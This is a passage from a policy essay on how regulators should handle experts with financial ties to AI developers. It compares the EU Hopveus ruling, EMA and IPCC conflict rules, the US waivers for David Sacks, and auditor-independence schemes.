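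The agency argued that the group had reached its conclusions collectively and that neither expert had led it. It also relied on its own policy, which it read as barring an investigator only from cases about the drug he was testing. The lower court had accepted these arguments and added that the company had not pointed to any specific sign of bias.

The Court of Justice rejected all of this. It held that a member can influence colleagues without leading them, and that the influence remains when the group gives a joint opinion. The company did not have to prove bias, which it could hardly have done because the discussions were confidential. The Court accepted that the agency may balance impartiality against the need for good advice, but held that it may not adopt inadequate restrictions "on the pretext of wishing to maximise the number of experts available".

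The Court overturned the lower court's judgment because of the conflicts of interest, but it annulled the refusal of Hopveus because the agency had consulted the wrong group. The agency's guidelines promised that it would consult its standing psychiatry group if a company made a timely and reasoned request, and it had assembled a different group instead. The Court never found that either expert was biased, and it did not finally decide whether the two drugs were rivals. But it held that a conflicted member of such a group "substantially vitiates the procedure", so a future decision could be annulled on that ground alone.

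Eight days after the judgment, the drug company Eisai announced that the agency had annulled its neurology group's advice on Leqembi, an Alzheimer's treatment, according to Citeline's *Leqembi's EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024). Patients had to wait because of a delay that had nothing to do with the drug itself.

The Court asked whether patients and doctors might treat one drug as an alternative to the other. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, an expert who consults for one frontier developer would probably have a conflict over every competitor's model too, because customers can switch between the leading general-purpose models more easily than patients can switch medicines.

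### Restrictions that depend on the tie

The European Medicines Agency (2024) also rewrote its rules. Under the new policy, in force since May 2025, an expert's role depends on the kind of tie, how recently it ended and the task the expert is needed for. The table gives the main rules for an ordinary committee member.

| Tie to a drug company | What the member may do |
|---|---|
| Current job, shares or general consultancy | Nothing |
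| Job or general consultancy that ended in the last three years | Work on other companies' drugs |
| Shares already sold | Everything |
| A company grant to her institution for her work | Everything except lead the assessment of that company's drugs |
| A spouse, parent or child who works for the company or owns its shares | Work on other companies' drugs |

The rules are stricter for people with more influence. Someone who left a drug company two years ago can sit on a scientific committee but not chair it. A member who intends to take a job with a company must tell the agency at once, even before signing a contract, and can do no further work for the agency. The agency publishes members' declarations, and the published minutes of its scientific committees list any restrictions it has applied. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Handling competing interests*, experts who join for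 a single case now face the same rules as committee members.

Two of the agency's definitions would fill gaps in the EU's rules for its AI panel. The agency treats anyone who controls a drug company, or significantly influences its decisions, as a drug company. An equivalent AI rule would cover a powerful investor in a developer. If a university department makes medicines, the agency applies the strict rules only to that department. In an earlier case, the Court had similarly held that a university hospital with a small manufacturing unit was not automatically a drug company (Baker McKenzie, 2023).

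When only a few people have the necessary knowledge and all of them have conflicts, the agency can call one as an "expert witness". The witness gives written or oral evidence but takes no part in the discussion or conclusions. She may attend only the part of the meeting that the company attends, and the company may question her. She therefore has less influence than IARC's invited specialists, and this arrangement fits the Court's concern about what conflicted members say in private.

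A three-year wait leaves an expert's knowledge more out of date in AI than in medicine. A researcher who left a developer in 2023 still understands how companies train models, but has never worked on the models a regulator must judge in 2026. The agency's rules would at least have allowed her to assess other developers' models during those three years.

### Deciding who is indispensable

Almost any expert can claim to be irreplaceable, so an exception for scarce knowledge needs someone to judge such claims. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has a standing committee for this, made up of the elected members of its Executive Committee and two people with legal expertise from UN agencies.

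Under the IPCC's policy (2024), the leaders of each working group check the authors' declarations and refer difficult cases to a committee. An author with a conflict usually resolves it by selling the investment that causes it or withdrawing from the discussions it affects. If neither is possible, the author may stay only in exceptional circumstances. The committee must find that the author makes a "unique contribution" and that the conflict will not harm the report, and it must publish both the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author. Authors can ask the committee to review a decision against them, and committee members withdraw from cases about themselves.

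Under the policy, a pending job application is a current interest, but the possibility of applying one day is not. The EU's AI panel leaves this question open.

A standing committee can treat similar cases alike because it sees many of them. In one routine case in 2013, the IPCC's committee considered further information from a member of the IPCC's leadership and concluded that the person had no conflict (IPCC, 2016). But most of the committee's members are IPCC leaders, who want good reports finished on time and may be reluctant to lose a prominent author. The IPCC also keeps the declarations confidential and destroys them five years after the assessment they concern ends. A committee for AI panels should have a majority of outsiders and publish every exception, along with the names of the bodies it asked for a less conflicted expert.

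### Waivers for US advisers

The test for a waiver from the US law on officials' financial conflicts depends on the official's role. A member of an advisory committee can receive a waiver if an official certifies that the government's need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. The FDA uses this test for its drug committees and must publish the financial interest and its reasons for the waiver, normally at least 15 days before the meeting. For other officials, the interest must be "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of their work, and the agency doesn't have to show that it needs the person.

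The White House applied the size test to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary status limited to 130 days' work a year. The Office of Senator Warren (2025) notes that special government employees follow more flexible ethics rules and may keep a private salary.

Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency assets. A March 2025 waiver let him work on cryptocurrency policy despite his remaining stakes, because they were less than 3.8% of his total investments. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the public could not verify this and asked for the total. His stakes could be worth up to $3.8 million if the total were $100 million, or up to $38 million if it were $1 billion, so a test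 based on percentages lets richer advisers keep larger stakes.

David Sacks also had extensive AI investments. Axios (2025) reported in June that, according to a White House memo, he was selling his holdings in companies such as xAI and Meta. He and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to The Public's Radio's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*. The New York Times counted 449, according to SFist's *Trump's SF AI and Crypto Czar David Sacks Apparently Enriching Himself* (2025). His disclosures listed many of these companies as hardware or software companies, though they marketed themselves as AI companies.

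Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments at a substantial cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had found no conflicts. That office's role is less clear than he suggested, because according to the cryptocurrency waiver, the White House consulted the office but the decision belonged to the White House.

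None of this shows that Sacks's investments changed his advice. He argued openly for light regulation, and in December 2025 he helped shape an order against state AI laws, which he may well have supported even if he had no investments. But the case for a waiver was weak. He was helping to make policy, not supplying technical facts for someone else to weigh, and the government could have heard his views on the industry without giving him the post. His current shares would have excluded him from any role at the European Medicines Agency. The IPCC would have had to explain publicly why nobody else could do the work if it wanted to appoint him.

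Sacks left the post in March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*. The test of need is available for such advisory committees. In October the White House gave its AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The White House also plans to appoint fewer special government employees, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *White House Trims Special Status for Private Sector Aides* (2026). That would mean fewer advisers on private salaries, but ordinary officials can still receive waivers under the size test.

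### Public institutes that hire from developers

A government can also turn conflicted experts into independent ones by employing them. In the model with four independent experts, hiring four more cuts the error from 25 to 12.5, the same reduction as adding four conflicted experts who have no bias. The UK's AI Security Institute has done this. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind before joining, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI.

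A new recruit from a developer still has former colleagues there and may own shares in the company. The institute can require her to sell the shares and bar her from testing her old employer's models for a time. US ethics rules generally impose this kind of bar for one year, unless the agency authorises an exception. A large enough institute could manage even the three years used in medicine. If it hired 20 people, four from each of five developers, 16 of them could still test any given model.

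When an institute runs its own tests, experts no longer all depend on the developer's results, so their errors are also less alike. The institute needs access to the models to run these tests. If a developer can withdraw that access, the institute has much the same reason to avoid offending the developer as a professor who relies on free use of a model. A legal right to test the models would remove that reason.

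Staff may also want to return to developers, which can pay far more than governments. The European Medicines Agency's rule on intended jobs would help, since a tester would have to stop work on AI models as soon as she decided to move to a developer. A long ban on returning to industry would be more thorough, but it could deter the people the institute most needs. Staff would find a shorter ban easier to accept if they were paid during it.

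### Evaluators that developers pay

Governments cannot hire everyone, so they will also rely on auditors who have a reason to please the developers that pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most, and measuring pollution is easier than judging whether an AI model is dangerous.

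A regulator could still copy the main features. Developers would pay into a fund, and the regulator would use it to pay evaluators the same fee whatever they found. Another team would repeat a sample of the tests. There are too few qualified evaluators today to assign them at random, but the regulator could choose them itself until there are more.

Financial auditing offers further rules. Since 2002, US law has barred audit firms from selling many other services to the public companies they audit, and has required the lead audit partner to change every five years. Members of the audit team must also wait a year before taking a senior financial post at the client. An AI evaluator would have an obvious conflict of interest if it also sold a developer advice on passing the evaluator's tests.

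Refusing payment solves only part of the problem, because an unpaid evaluator such as METR still depends on the developer for free access to its models. A contract could guarantee that access for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator publishes. It should also let the evaluator tell the regulator if the developer refuses a request for information.

Regulators will also have to decide whether evaluators' staff can sit on their panels. The European Medicines Agency treats contract research organisations, which run trials for drug companies, as drug companies. An AI regulator that copied this rule would exclude everyone who works for an evaluator that developers pay, including some of the outsiders who know frontier models best. The regulator could still question them as expert witnesses.

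### Exclusion or managed participation

The case for strict exclusion is that a regulator can get a conflicted expert's knowledge without giving her a seat on the panel. It can demand documents from developers and question their engineers in a recorded hearing. It mainly loses what the engineers would have told the panel in private, where nobody could check it. Writing about the European Medicines Agency, the independent French medical journal Prescrire rejects the idea that good scientific advice and independence are competing needs, and calls it a myth that ties to industry prove expertise. A strict rule also gives scientists who hope to advise governments a reason to turn down developers' money, so the supply of independent experts may grow.

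Supporters of managed participation can answer that a panel has to know what to ask. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed a hacking test, but the testers gave it only ten attempts at each task, when a real attacker would make thousands. Someone who has run such tests at a rival company may immediately see this problem, which a panel of academics might never raise.

They can also question the assumption that independent experts are unbiased. If the four independent experts in the model all estimated 6 points too high, their average would have an error of 25 + 36 = 61. Adding four conflicted experts who estimated 6 points too low would cancel the bias and reduce the error to 12.5. This is a real possibility in AI, where people at companies and universities tend to disagree about the pace of progress.

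In medicine, strict conflict-of-interest rules may exclude people whose advice is needed. EFA (2025), a European federation of allergy and asthma patients' groups, warns that the new policy could exclude patient representatives because they have also advised companies on what patients need. The legal publisher Lexis+ expects the Hopveus judgment to cause most difficulty for rare diseases, where nearly all of the few qualified experts work with industry. The drug industry's European federation also complains of expert shortages in Citeline's *EMA's Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts*, though its members would benefit from looser rules.

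The argument for excluding conflicted experts is much stronger when a panel chooses the level of a threshold. Working for a developer teaches an expert how models behave, but it gives her no special insight into how many expected deaths a cure is worth. Nobody with a current financial tie to a developer needs to take part in that choice.

Estimating the risk is different, because the knowledge lost by excluding these experts may change the estimate. Current employees and consultants should give evidence as witnesses, and former employees who have sold their shares could join the panel when it assesses other companies' models. If the panel publishes its questions and the answers, with dangerous details removed, a rival's engineer or an outside critic can point out anything a witness got wrong.
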